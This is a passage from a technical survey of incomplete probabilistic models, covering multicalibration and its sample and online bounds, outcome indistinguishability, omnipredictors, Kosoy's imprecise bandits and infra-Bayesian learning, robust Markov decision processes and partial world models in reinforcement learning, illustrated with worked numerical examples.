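3. Compare the average forecast in a category with an estimate of its average outcome. If the gap is too large, add it to every forecast in the category, and move any result outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearer end.
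4. Repeat step 3 until no category needs correcting. Then replace the forecasts in each bin with their average.

Suppose the forecast is 0.5 for everyone, but the true probability is 0.7 for half the population and 0.3 for the other half. The forecast is calibrated for the population as a whole. If the first half is one of the groups, the algorithm adds 0.2 to the forecasts for that half. The mean squared distance between the forecasts and the true probabilities was 0.04, and this correction reduces it by 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02. Subtracting 0.2 from the forecasts for the other half would reduce it to zero.

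The same calculation limits the number of corrections in general. If $\delta$ is the exact gap in a category, then within that category

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p^*-p)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(p^*-p-\delta)^2\big] = 2\delta\,\mathbb{E}[p^*-p]-\delta^2=\delta^2.$$

A correction to a fraction $\beta$ of the population therefore reduces the mean squared distance by $\beta\delta^2$. If all forecasts start at 1/2, this distance starts at no more than 1/4, and it cannot fall below zero. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1, there are ten bins, and every group contains at least a tenth of the population. The smallest category that counts is a thousandth of the population, so each correction reduces the distance by at least 0.00001, and there can be at most 25,000 corrections. Sampling error raises this limit by a constant factor. The limit does not depend on the number of groups or on how complicated the true probabilities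 are.

Using the predictor on new cases also requires the corrections. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes the practical solution of saving them as a list and applying them in order to each new case.

The corrections never increase the mean squared error if the estimated gaps are accurate, although the final averaging can increase it slightly. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that some multicalibrated predictor has an error at most $6\alpha$ above that of the best predictor in any chosen set. This bound is loose, because with a tolerance of 0.01 it allows 0.06 of extra error, more than the whole initial error in the example.

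### Data and computing time

Checking every group takes time proportional to the number of groups. A faster search needs a method for weak agnostic learning. Such a method must find a rule that predicts the labels at least slightly better than guessing whenever some rule in a class does noticeably better. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that multicalibration and weak agnostic learning are about equally hard. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, multicalibration therefore takes time at least equal to some fixed power of the number of groups in the worst case.

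Reusing data is also risky. Each correction changes which people fall into which category, so later checks depend on earlier results, and the algorithm can end up fitting accidents of the sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues avoid this with differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect the answer to any check. The number of examples they need grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and with $\alpha^{-5.5}$ (when the bin width equals $\alpha$). *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) reports that, for finite classes, the number of examples grows like $\varepsilon^{-3}$, where $\varepsilon$ is its measure of multicalibration error, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data. No method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

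Ordinary recalibration takes less computation because it adjusts all forecasts with a single curve and ignores the groups. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) tests two versions on American Community Survey data about laptop computers, using a LightGBM model, which combines many decision trees. Isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never decreases, reduced the multicalibration error on test data from 0.047 to 0.032. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, increased it to 0.406. Platt scaling also increased the overall calibration error from 0.035 to 0.383, so the curve fitted the whole population badly, not just a few groups.

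These results show that ordinary recalibration sometimes removes part of the error, but they do not test correcting each group separately. A single recalibration curve could not help in the two-halves example, because it would change everyone's forecast of 0.5 in the same way. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) cites experiments and real-world implementations in which multicalibration improved accuracy on mixed populations. Whether the gain justifies the extra data depends on how much the groups still differ after ordinary recalibration.

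### Forecasting one case at a time

In the online version, cases arrive in sequence and an adversary may choose the outcomes. Defensive forecasting is one of several methods that achieve multicalibration in this setting. For a group $g$, which may depend on the data $x_t$ and on the forecast $p_t$, the error after $T$ rounds is

$$\sum_v\Big|\sum_{t\,:\,p_t=v} g(x_t,p_t)\,(p_t-y_t)\Big|,$$

where $y_t$ is the outcome and $g$ is 1 when the round belongs to the group and 0 otherwise. The multicalibration error is the largest such error over all groups.

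Algorithms from 2025 keep this error to order $T^{2/3}\sqrt{\log|G|}$ for $|G|$ groups, up to logarithmic factors in $T$. The exponent comes from balancing two sources of error for a forecaster that knows the true probability on every round and predicts the nearest of $m$ values. Rounding adds a total error of up to about $T/m$. Chance adds about $\sqrt{T/m}$ at each value, or $\sqrt{mT}$ in total. The two are equal when $m = T^{1/3}$, which makes each about $T^{2/3}$, or 10,000 for a million rounds. A minimax argument extends the result to forecasters that do not know the probabilities.

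Ordinary calibration is slightly easier. Dagan and colleagues showed in 2025 that a forecaster can achieve an exponent just below 2/3 by choosing forecasts whose errors cancel. The best known lower bound for ordinary calibration is of order $T^{0.544}$. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that an exponent below 2/3 is not achievable in general for multicalibration, even with only three groups.

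In the proof, the data on each round reveal the true probability. The three groups contain the rounds on which the forecast is well above that probability, well below it, and close to it. If the forecaster deviates from the true probability to cancel its errors, it accumulates bias in one of the first two groups. If it stays close, chance errors accumulate in the third. Either way, the error is of order $T^{2/3}$.

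These groups depend on the forecast itself. If the groups depend only on the data and their number is fixed, one can achieve the same exponent as for ordinary calibration by running a separate calibration algorithm for each combination of groups, which means eight algorithms for three groups. But the number of algorithms doubles with each additional group, and *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* shows that the $T^{2/3}$ bound holds again, up to logarithmic factors, when the number of groups grows like $(\log T)^3$.

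### Telling real outcomes from simulated ones

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, describe a similar goal in terms of tests. Choose an individual at random, then either take the real outcome $o_i^*$ or simulate an outcome $\tilde o_i$ that is 1 with the forecast probability $p_i$. A test examines the individual and the outcome, and outputs 0 or 1. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a class of tests if every test $A$ in the class satisfies

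$$\Big|\Pr\big[A(i,o_i^*)=1\big]-\Pr\big[A(i,\tilde o_i)=1\big]\Big|\le\varepsilon.$$

In the two-halves example, one possible test outputs 1 when an individual is in the first half and has a positive outcome. It outputs 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 on real outcomes and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on simulated ones. The difference of 0.10 is the size of the group times its calibration error. It is also the expected profit of a gambler who buys a ticket that pays the test's output at the forecaster's price.

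Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access to the predictor. They illustrate them with a medical board that audits forecasts of five-year survival.

1. With no access, the board sees a patient's file and an outcome, either real or simulated.
2. With sample access, it also sees the forecast for that patient.
3. With oracle access, it can ask for the forecast for any other patient as well.
4. With code access, it can read the program that makes the forecasts.

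The first level is equivalent to multi-accuracy and the second to multicalibration, for closely related collections of tests and groups. Access to the forecast matters, for example, when everyone in a group has a true probability of 1/2 but the predictor gives 1 to half of them and 0 to the rest. A test with access to the forecast can output 1 when the forecast is 1 but the outcome is 0. This combination never occurs with simulated outcomes, but it occurs for a quarter of the group in reality.

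The last two levels can require much larger predictors. At the first two levels, a predictor of size about $s/\varepsilon^2$ is enough for tests that a circuit of size $s$ can carry out. If each test can also make $q$ queries to the predictor, the size given by Dwork and colleagues rises to $s\,q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$, because each correction has to include a copy of the test that prompted it and a copy of the previous predictor for each query. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and two queries, the factor multiplying $s$ rises from 100 to about $10^{30}$, ignoring constants.

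Some of this computation appears unavoidable. A test with oracle access can use the predictor's outputs on easy problems to check its outputs on harder ones, then use those to check still harder ones. Passing simple tests can therefore require the predictor to solve very hard problems. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk scores, such as those used in courts, should be able to query the algorithm instead of only seeing its past forecasts.

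A predictor can pass every efficient test and still be far from the true probabilities. Suppose half the population is certain to have a positive outcome and the other half is certain not to, but no efficient computation can distinguish the two halves. A forecast of 1/2 for everyone then passes every efficient test at the first level, though it is wrong by 1/2 for each person.

### From tests to convex sets

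A collection of tests defines an incomplete model of a single case. Fix the predictor, and let $\mu$ be a candidate for the true joint law of individuals and outcomes. The difference between a test's probability of outputting 1 on real and on simulated outcomes is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(i,o)\sim\mu}\big[A(i,o)-p_i\,A(i,1)-(1-p_i)\,A(i,0)\big].$$

The expression in brackets does not depend on $\mu$, so its expectation is linear in $\mu$. Requiring this expectation to lie between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ for every test therefore defines a convex set of laws, as bounds on probabilities do. This holds at all four levels of access because the predictor is fixed before the tests run.

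In the two-halves example, suppose a law assigns rates $a$ and $b$ to the two halves, and everyone's forecast is 0.5. If the only test compares the overall rates with zero tolerance, the predictor passes under every law with $a + b = 1$. These laws form a line segment that includes the true rates, 0.7 and 0.3, because the forecast is right about the overall rate and the test does not constrain the difference between the halves. Adding a second test, for the first half alone, shrinks the segment to the point where both rates are 0.5. This excludes the true rates, so the predictor fails and needs correcting.

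Kosoy starts with a convex set as a hypothesis and moves the forecasts towards it. With multicalibration, the user starts with tests, and the convex set depends on the forecasts the algorithm learns from data. The user does not need to know any rates in advance, and no hypothesis about them has to be true. However, the constraints apply only on average over the population that supplied the data, whereas Kosoy's labelling model constrains the label of every image, however rare.

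The predictor assigns a probability to every person, even when the tests do not determine what that probability should be. Anyone who uses a forecast of 0.5 therefore needs to know which tests the predictor has passed.

### Which decisions the forecasts support

The same medical forecast can inform several decisions with different costs. Gopalan and colleagues ask when a single predictor can serve all of them. Let $\ell(y,t)$ be the loss from action $t$ when the outcome is $y$, and let $k_\ell(p)$ be the action with the lowest expected loss if the outcome has probability $p$. An omnipredictor allows a user to choose nearly as well as the best rule $c$ in a comparison class $\mathcal C$, for every loss in a given family. In the main case, the user simply takes the action $k_\ell(p)$, and the guarantee is

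$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y,k_\ell(p(x)))\big]\le\min_{c\in\mathcal C}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y,c(x))\big]+\delta.$$

Suppose treatment costs 0.6 and an untreated illness costs 1, so treatment is worthwhile when the risk exceeds 0.6. In the two-halves example, a doctor who relies on the forecast of 0.5 treats nobody, at an average cost of 0.5. With the corrected forecasts, the doctor treats only the first half, and the average cost falls to 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. If the price of treatment drops to 0.4, the corrected forecasts still lead to the best decision without retraining. The doctor again treats only the first half, at an average cost of 0.35, whereas the forecast of 0.5 would lead the doctor to treat everyone, at a cost of 0.4.

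Gopalan and colleagues prove that multicalibration produces an omnipredictor for all convex losses whose slope is at most $B$, with $\delta = 2\alpha B$. They extend the definition from groups to functions, so that $\alpha$ limits the average covariance between $c(x)$ and the outcome among cases with the same forecast. Among the cases with forecast $v$, replacing $c(x)$ with its average among those with the same outcome cannot increase a convex loss. Multicalibration makes the averages for positive and negative outcomes nearly equal, so a constant action does almost as well as $c$, and the best constant action is $k_\ell(v)$.

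Convexity matters here, as an example with a non-convex loss shows. Suppose half the patients have normal temperature and will recover, while a quarter are too hot and a quarter too cold, and will not recover without help. Let $c$ be 0 for normal patients, 1 for hot ones and −1 for cold ones. The covariance between $c$ and recovery is zero, so a forecast of 1/2 for everyone is multicalibrated for $c$. A clinic can cool a patient (1), warm them (−1) or do nothing (0). Suppose its loss is 1 if it treats someone who would recover anyway or fails to treat someone who would not, and 0 otherwise, whichever treatment it uses. Following $c$ gives zero loss. The forecast is the same for everyone, so a clinic that chooses an action from the forecast alone treats everyone alike and has an average loss of 1/2, whichever action it chooses.

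A different set of tests removes the need for convexity. For outcomes of 0 and 1,

$$\ell(y,c(x)) = \ell(0,c(x)) + y\,\Delta_\ell(c(x)),\qquad \Delta_\ell(t)=\ell(1,t)-\ell(0,t).$$

The forecasts therefore give the right expected loss for $c$ if $(y-p(x))\,\Delta_\ell(c(x))$ averages to zero, which is a multi-accuracy condition. Calibration also makes them give the right expected loss for $k_\ell(p(x))$, because this action depends only on the forecast. The expected loss of $k_\ell(p(x))$ under the forecasts is no higher than that of $c(x)$, so the same is true under the real outcomes.

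*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) credits later work with the stronger theorem that calibration and multi-accuracy are enough even for non-convex losses. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) makes explicit that the multi-accuracy tests must use functions derived from the losses. For the clinic, $\Delta_\ell(c)$ is −1 at normal temperature and 1 otherwise, so the constant forecast fails the test. The user must therefore know the family of possible losses when choosing the tests.

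Outcomes with more than two values need more than one number per forecast. In an example from Gopalan and colleagues, an outcome is 0 with probability 0.4 and otherwise uniform between 0.8 and 1. The best action for squared loss is the mean, 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, while the best action for absolute loss is the median, about 0.83. The mean alone doesn't determine the median. *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (2024) extends omniprediction to such cases by having the predictor forecast a set of statistics sufficient for every loss in the family.

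Untested features are most dangerous when other people's choices depend on them. Suppose an insurer has tested only the overall rate in the two-halves example and offers everyone a policy that costs 0.5 and pays 1 if they fall ill. If everyone buys, the insurer breaks even. But if customers know which half they belong to, only those with a risk of 0.7 will buy, and the insurer will lose 0.2 per policy on average.

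## Acting on a partial hypothesis

An agent that knows which features its hypothesis leaves open can avoid losses like the insurer's by choosing the action with the best guaranteed result.

An incomplete model for an agent assigns to each action $a$ a convex set $M(a)$ of probability distributions over outcomes. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, a master's thesis by Kosoy, gives the example of a doctor who chooses the doses of several drugs every month. The probability of symptom A depends on the doses and on one unknown number for each patient. Nobody can predict symptom B. The probability of symptom C depends on whether A and B are present and on a few more unknown numbers. The set for each choice of doses therefore fixes some probabilities and leaves that of symptom B free.

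### The maximin value

Let $r(a,o)$ be the reward when action $a$ leads to outcome $o$. The guaranteed reward of an action is its expected reward under the least favourable distribution in its set,

$$f^M(a) = \min_{\mu\in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mu}[r(a,o)],$$

and the maximin value of the model is the largest guarantee that any action offers, $\max_a f^M(a)$.

Suppose an agent earns 1 for each bit it guesses correctly in a sequence where the second bit of each pair copies the first. It can guarantee a reward of 1 on the second bit of each pair. On the first bit, an adversary who can predict the guess will always choose the other bit, so a deterministic agent is guaranteed nothing. If the agent instead guesses by tossing a coin after the adversary has chosen, its expected reward on that bit is 1/2. The maximin value is therefore an average of 0.5 per bit without randomization and 0.75 with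 it. To model a hidden coin toss, one can treat each probability distribution over guesses as a separate action.

An environment satisfies $M$ if, after every history, each action $a$ would lead to an outcome distribution in $M(a)$. The environment can choose a different distribution each time and can react to what the agent has done. Appel and Kosoy define the regret of a policy $\pi$ over $T$ rounds as

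$$\max_{\theta \text{ satisfies } M}\Big(T\max_a f^M(a) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T r(a_t,o_t)\Big]\Big).$$

An agent learns a class of hypotheses if this regret is sublinear for every hypothesis in the class. Its long-run average reward is then at least the maximin value of every hypothesis that the environment satisfies. If several hypotheses are true, the highest of their maximin values is the lower bound.

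### Two buttons

Suppose the agent sees a bit $s$ in each round and then chooses between two buttons. Button A gives a reward of $s$, and button B always gives a reward of 0.4. There are four deterministic rules for choosing a button, with the following guaranteed rewards per round.

| Rule | $s$ unconstrained | $s=1$ at least half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always B | 0.4 | 0.4 |
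| A when $s=1$, otherwise B | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| B when $s=1$, otherwise A | 0 | 0.2 |

If $s$ is unconstrained, the worst case for the third rule is that every bit is 0. The rule therefore guarantees no more reward than "always B", and the maximin criterion ranks the two equally, even though the third rule never earns less and earns 0.6 more whenever a bit of $s$ is 1. An agent that always pressed B would have no regret relative to this hypothesis even if every bit were 1.

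One could break the tie by rejecting any rule that another rule matches or beats in every case. But this remedy would fail if reading the bit lowered the reward by even 0.001, because the third rule would then guarantee only 0.399 and maximin would select "always B".

If we add the hypothesis that, given any history, $s$ is 1 with probability at least 1/2, the third rule guarantees 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, and "always B" has a regret of 0.3 per round. More generally, if $s$ is 1 with probability at least $q$, the third rule guarantees $0.4 + 0.6q$. Even $q = 0.01$ raises the guarantee to 0.406, but "always B" then loses only 0.006 per round relative to the maximin value. An agent with a regret bound of $\sqrt T$ could therefore press B for almost 28,000 rounds without violating the bound.

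The agent therefore needs hypotheses that set a lower bound on its opportunities. The unconstrained hypothesis is true in every environment, but an agent can have low regret relative to it without ever using the bit. If the class also contains the hypothesis with a lower bound of 1/2, and that hypothesis is true, an agent that learns the class must eventually average at least 0.7.

### What acting adds to forecasting

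Unlike a forecaster, which sees the same data whatever it predicts, an agent sees only the consequences of its own actions. Suppose there is no bit to read, and the agent has two hypotheses about button A. Under the first, A gives an average reward of at least 0.7 after any history. The second places no constraint on A. Button B still gives a reward of 0.4. While the agent presses B, its observations fit both hypotheses equally well. It has to explore by pressing A, and if A gives no reward, the agent forgoes 0.4 with each press.

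The agent can act on the favourable hypothesis without proving it. No number of trials could prove it, because an adversary could give high rewards for a while and then stop. The agent can instead keep pressing A until its total reward after $n$ presses falls more than, say, $2\sqrt n$ below $0.7n$. If A gives a reward of 0.7 on each of the first 1,000 presses and then nothing, the agent gives up after about 95 more. By then it has averaged 0.64 per press, which is still more than B would have given.

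Actions can also do permanent damage. Appel and Kosoy's definition rules this out between rounds. The set $M(a)$ is the same after every history, so no earlier action can lower what $a$ guarantees. When each action is a policy for a whole episode, a mistake can affect the rest of that episode but not the next one.

Without such resets, partial hypotheses do not remove traps. Gelb's two environments swap the directions to permanent heaven and hell. Suppose heaven gives a reward of 1 per step and hell gives 0. If each environment is a separate hypothesis, both hypotheses have a maximin value of 1, and no agent can have low regret for both. If a single hypothesis leaves open which environment is real, its maximin value is 1/2, and an agent that chooses a direction by tossing a coin has no regret, even though it ends up in hell half the time.

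### The route to infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy's first results on incomplete models covered only forecasting. In a 2018 research agenda, she proposed extending them to reinforcement learning by judging each policy on its lowest expected utility over a convex set of environments. She called a class of such sets learnable if some learning rule came arbitrarily close to the best guarantee for every set in the class as the agent became more patient. To deal with traps, she suggested an adviser who knows the dangers and sometimes takes over from the agent. In 2020, Kosoy and Diffractor developed the approach into infra-Bayesianism, which combines sets of probability distributions with reinforcement learning and includes a rule for updating on observations. The 2024 thesis gave regret bounds for a simple class of problems, and Kosoy and Appel presented the more general theory in 2025.

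An agent needs a special update rule because conditioning each measure separately can make it abandon a good plan. In the earlier model, each of two bits is 1 with probability 1/2, but the bits may depend on each other in any way. After the agent sees the first bit, a seller offers it a ticket for 0.4 that pays 1 if the second bit is 1. Buying the ticket regardless of the first bit has an expected profit of exactly 0.1 under every measure in the model. But once the agent conditions each measure on the first bit, the probability that the second is 1 can be anything from 0 to 1. In the worst case the ticket loses 0.4, so the agent declines it whichever bit it saw.

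The infra-Bayesian rule avoids this by tracking what each measure implies for the histories that did not occur. Suppose the first bit was 1. Under the measure that makes the two bits always differ, the ticket is now certain to lose 0.4, but after a 0 it would have been certain to gain 0.6. Counting both cases gives the original expected profit of 0.1, so the agent still buys. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler described an equivalent rule in 1993.

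### Imprecise bandits

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* studies the simplest case of learning, in which the agent repeatedly chooses an action, or arm. Each arm has a fixed but unknown credal set. In each round, an adversary sees the chosen arm and picks a distribution from that arm's set, and the agent observes an outcome drawn from that distribution. The adversary's choice can depend on earlier rounds, but no other state carries over between rounds.

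In one of the thesis's examples, an algorithm sets a city's traffic lights each day. Residents drive to either the beach or the cinema, on different roads. The expected total number of trips is an unknown constant, but the split can depend on the weather, the films and the lights themselves. A standard bandit model with random rewards does not apply, because the split has no fixed distribution. An adversarial linear bandit does not apply either, because drivers may change their behaviour abruptly when a light's duration crosses some threshold. An incomplete model can hold the expected total constant and leave the split open. In the worst case everyone takes the road with the longer average wait, so the best guarantee comes from giving the two roads equal waits.

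A more abstract example shows how the agent can learn. There are three outcomes, 0, 1 and 2, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for outcome 2 and nothing otherwise. The probability distributions over the outcomes form a triangle, and at each corner one outcome has probability 1. Each arm is an angle, and its credal set is the part of a line through the triangle's centre that lies inside the triangle. The direction of the line is the arm's angle plus an unknown angle $\theta$.

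If the line is parallel to the side joining corners 0 and 1, outcome 2 has probability 1/3 everywhere on it. If the line passes through corner 2, the adversary can choose the point at the other end, where outcome 2 has probability 0. The maximin value is 1/3, and the agent has to find the arm that guarantees it.

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB (for "imprecise upper confidence bound"), relies on optimism:

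1. Start with every hypothesis in the class.
2. Find the remaining hypothesis with the highest maximin value, and choose the arm that achieves it.
3. Pull that arm repeatedly and average the outcomes, until the average strongly contradicts at least one remaining hypothesis.
4. Discard every hypothesis that the average contradicts by more than a margin proportional to $1/\sqrt\tau$, where $\tau$ is the number of pulls. Return to step 2.

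The average outcome is informative even though the adversary can change the distribution on every pull. All the distributions come from the same convex set, so their average is in the set too. The average outcome is typically within about $1/\sqrt\tau$ of the set, so the true hypothesis probably survives step 4.

Suppose the average frequencies of outcomes 0, 1 and 2 are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The agent has earned only 0.2 per round, but it can infer $\theta$, up to sampling error, from the line that runs from the centre of the triangle through this point. If all three frequencies are 1/3, the agent learns nothing, because every possible line passes through the centre, but it has earned the full maximin value. An adversary that stays near the centre therefore slows the learning but can't push the agent's average reward far below that value.

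### How fast the agent learns

Kosoy proves the regret bound for hypotheses that impose linear equations on the expected outcome, with coefficients that depend linearly on the unknown parameters. Over $N$ rounds, and up to logarithmic factors, IUCB's expected regret is at most of order

$$\frac{R\,D_Z^2\,D_W^{5/6}}{S}\sqrt N + D_Z^2\,C.$$

$D_Z$ is the dimension of the space that contains the hypotheses, $D_W$ is the number of independent equations that each hypothesis imposes, and $C$ is the range of the reward. The number of arms does not appear and can be infinite, because the algorithm only pulls arms that are best under some hypothesis.

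The other two parameters are less familiar. $R$ measures the size of the hypotheses in a norm based on their effects on outcomes. It resembles a condition number in numerical analysis, because a large value means some differences between hypotheses are hard to detect with some arms but matter a lot with others. $S$ is a generalized sine of the angle at which a credal set meets the boundary of the set of all possible distributions. If the angle is small, a slight error in the hypothesis can move the worst-case distribution far. $S$ is 1 for a hypothesis that fixes one conditional probability, and at least $1/k$ for one that fixes the probabilities of $k$ logically independent events.

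The bound grows like $\sqrt N$, as it does for ordinary bandits, but its constants are large. For at least the first ten million rounds of the triangle example, the explicit version of the bound exceeds the agent's maximum possible loss, even with favourable values of $R$ and $S$. The thesis also leaves out computing time.

Ordinary linear bandits, in which the expected reward is a linear function of the arm, are a special case. For them, Kosoy's regret bound grows like $D_Z^2\sqrt N$, while an earlier algorithm achieves $D_Z\sqrt N$ up to logarithmic factors. In ten dimensions, Kosoy's bound is ten times larger and takes 100 times as many rounds to guarantee a given average regret. Kosoy proves that any bound in terms of these parameters must include $D_Z$, $R$ and $S$, but whether it must include $D_W$ remains open.

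Regret can grow as slowly as $\log N$ if mistakes are easy to detect. This is the case if, whenever an over-optimistic hypothesis recommends an arm that is not the best under the true hypothesis, the two hypotheses' credal sets for that arm are at least some fixed distance apart. The error then soon becomes detectable from the outcomes. Some repeated zero-sum games with unknown payoffs satisfy this condition, but the triangle does not because all its credal sets meet at the centre.

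Requiring linear equations excludes the hypothesis that mattered in the two-button example, because "at least half the time" is an inequality. Inequalities can be much harder to learn, since outcomes far from an inequality's boundary reveal little about where the boundary lies. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* describes a family of problems in $D$ dimensions whose hypotheses approach inequalities. In the limit, every agent's regret grows at least like $N^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$. The exponent is 0.5 for $D = 5$ and 0.9 for $D = 21$, and it approaches 1 as $D$ grows, so no exponent below 1 bounds the regret in every dimension. The two-button case is easy because there is only one probability to bound and the agent sees the bit whichever button it presses.

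### Beyond linear constraints

Appel and Kosoy allow any closed convex set of distributions for each action, including sets defined by inequalities. They characterize which problems have a regret bound of order $T^p$ with $p < 1$, provided that the agent can forecast outcomes well enough. This depends on how much reward the agent may have to give up relative to hypotheses that it can barely distinguish from its current forecasts. Such a bound exists if this amount shrinks at least as fast as some power of the forecasting error, but not if it shrinks more slowly than every power. For linear constraints, their method reduces the factor $D_Z^2$ in Kosoy's bound to $D_Z$, which closes the gap with ordinary linear bandits.

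The forecasts come from a prediction market with one bettor for each hypothesis, much as in Kosoy's earlier forecaster. Unlike that forecaster, this one has an explicit rate for finitely many hypotheses and outcomes, but the rate covers only forecasts of the current round's outcome. Appel and Kosoy measure errors by the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected squared distances between the forecasts and a true hypothesis add up to at most $\ln(2|\mathcal H|/\delta)$, where $|\mathcal H|$ is the number of hypotheses. For 16 hypotheses and $\delta = 0.01$, this bound is about 8.1, however long the agent runs.

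Forecasts that agree with a true hypothesis can still mislead an agent. Suppose the hypothesis is that an arm's average reward is at least 0.7, and the actual average is 0.8. A forecast of 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis but too optimistic. The market therefore adds a pessimistic bettor, who profits whenever forecast rewards are systematically higher than actual ones. To keep this bettor from winning too much, the market has to correct such forecasts.

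### Robust Markov decision processes

Operations researchers and control theorists have long planned for sets of possible distributions. In a Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A robust Markov decision process replaces these probabilities with a set of distributions for each state and action, and an adversary picks one from the set at every step.

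According to Appel and Kosoy, most work on learning in robust Markov decision processes assumes that each set is a ball around a central distribution, and that the agent trains in an environment that follows the central distributions. In practice this environment is usually a simulator, and the balls allow for differences between the simulator and the real world. Suppose a robot's simulator contains a door that opens on each attempt with probability 0.75. If the designer allows an error of 0.15 either way, the robot plans for a probability of 0.6, or about 1.67 attempts on average instead of 1.33. But if the real door opens only half the time, the guarantee fails, and more training in the simulator won't reveal the problem.

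An agent that learned incomplete models could instead start with several hypotheses, such as "the door opens with probability at least 0.6" and "at least 0.4", and test them on the real door. Appel and Kosoy found one earlier study of learning from a real robust process, but each set in that study either was a single distribution or was known in advance.

Research on zero-sum games had also produced a regret bound for this problem, because the adversary in a robust process is equivalent to an opponent in a game. For $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, with rewards on a comparable scale, this bound is of order $H(SA)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. Appel and Kosoy prove a bound of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, up to logarithmic factors, which grows more slowly with the number of episodes but faster with the number of states. If one ignores constants and logarithms, the new bound is better only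 after about $S^7A$ episodes, or about 156,000 for five states and two actions.

Their algorithm is also computationally inefficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve regret proportional to $\sqrt T$. They cite an efficient algorithm for zero-sum games with regret of this order, but it requires the agent to see the opponent's moves. This requirement is reasonable in a board game, but not when the opponent represents everything the agent's hypothesis leaves out.

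## Reinforcement learning models that leave features out

In an incomplete model, whatever is left out counts as a possible opponent. Many practical agents also plan with models that leave features out, but they do so because a complete model of a busy street or a video game would take too much data and computing power to learn. These agents usually ignore the missing features.

### Predicting a few events

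*Learning to Make Predictions In Partially Observable Environments Without a Generative Model* (Talvitie and Singh, 2014) uses the street game Three Card Monte as an example. A dealer shows which of three cards is the ace, turns them face down, swaps two at a time, and eventually asks the player to find the ace. The player needs to know where the ace is, but not which cards the dealer will swap next.

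An ordinary model is complete, so even after the crowd and the weather are deleted from the data, it must still predict the swaps, which can be as complicated as the dealer's thinking. Talvitie and Singh instead propose a prediction profile model, which takes the swaps as input and predicts only the answers to chosen questions, such as "if I turn over card 1, will it be the ace?" It needs three states, one for each position of the ace, however the dealer chooses the swaps.

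The copying rule has the same form, because it predicts each second bit from the first but does not predict the first. An incomplete model of the card game would likewise specify how each swap moves the ace, but not which swaps occur.

The method assumes that the answers can take only finitely many combinations of values, and that someone has already chosen the questions. An agent can act optimally using the answers and the latest observation if together they contain everything the best action depends on. In the card game, the best action depends on the ace's position and whether the dealer has asked for a guess.

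Because the model doesn't predict the swaps, the agent can't use it to simulate whole games. Talvitie and Singh instead give its predictions to an algorithm that learns a policy by trial and error. In their test, the dealer swapped the least-used pair half the time and asked for a guess one time in ten. The average prediction error over 20 trials fell to zero once there was enough training data, and the agent did as well as one that received the true answers. The agent lost more often than it won when it used predictions from an ordinary 30-state model.

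### Leaving out actions

A model can also leave out actions that are not worth considering. *What can I do here?* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory of such models for single actions. *Temporally Abstract Partial Models* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) extends the theory to options, which are courses of action that last several steps, such as driving to a location.

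Each option has an intent, a desired probability distribution over the outcomes of carrying it out. A state and an option form an affordance if the actual distribution is within a tolerance $\zeta$ of the intended one. The agent models and plans with only these pairs. Its plan is optimal if the model is exact for these pairs and they include an optimal option in every state.

Small errors can be costly over long horizons. For single actions, the bound on the loss from planning with the intended outcomes is

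$$\frac{2\zeta\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step, and a reward $k$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^k$ times as much as one now. With $R_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\zeta = 0.01$, the bound is 1.8, while the largest possible total is 10.

Khetarpal and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated taxi in a 5-by-5 grid, with 500 states and 75 options, which make 37,500 state-option pairs. Restricting the model to the 4,000 pairs that end at the four pick-up and drop-off points significantly reduced the data it needed. Restricting it to 25,000 pairs made no significant difference. Restricting only the planning, with the same learned model, did not help either, so the gain came from learning a better model. The agent could also learn which pairs to keep, and it then needed only 2,000 of them.

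Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues applied the idea to a robot arm in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026), using large language models both to select the affordable actions and to predict their results. They report higher rewards than with full world models. In a separate test with the task of stacking three blocks, they gave the planner a perfect simulator but varied the accuracy of the affordances. Wrong affordances led to "catastrophic failures", especially when the planner had little time to search, because perfect predictions help little if the planner never considers the right action.

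### Predicting values only

Value equivalence drops every detail that makes no difference to the values a planner computes. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the Bellman update, a calculation that many planning methods repeat:

$$\mathcal T_\pi v(s) = \mathbb E\big[r(s,A)+\gamma v(S')\big].$$

Here $v$ assigns a number to each state, $A$ is the action that policy $\pi$ chooses in state $s$, and $S'$ is the next state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and functions $v$ if they produce the same updates for all of them.

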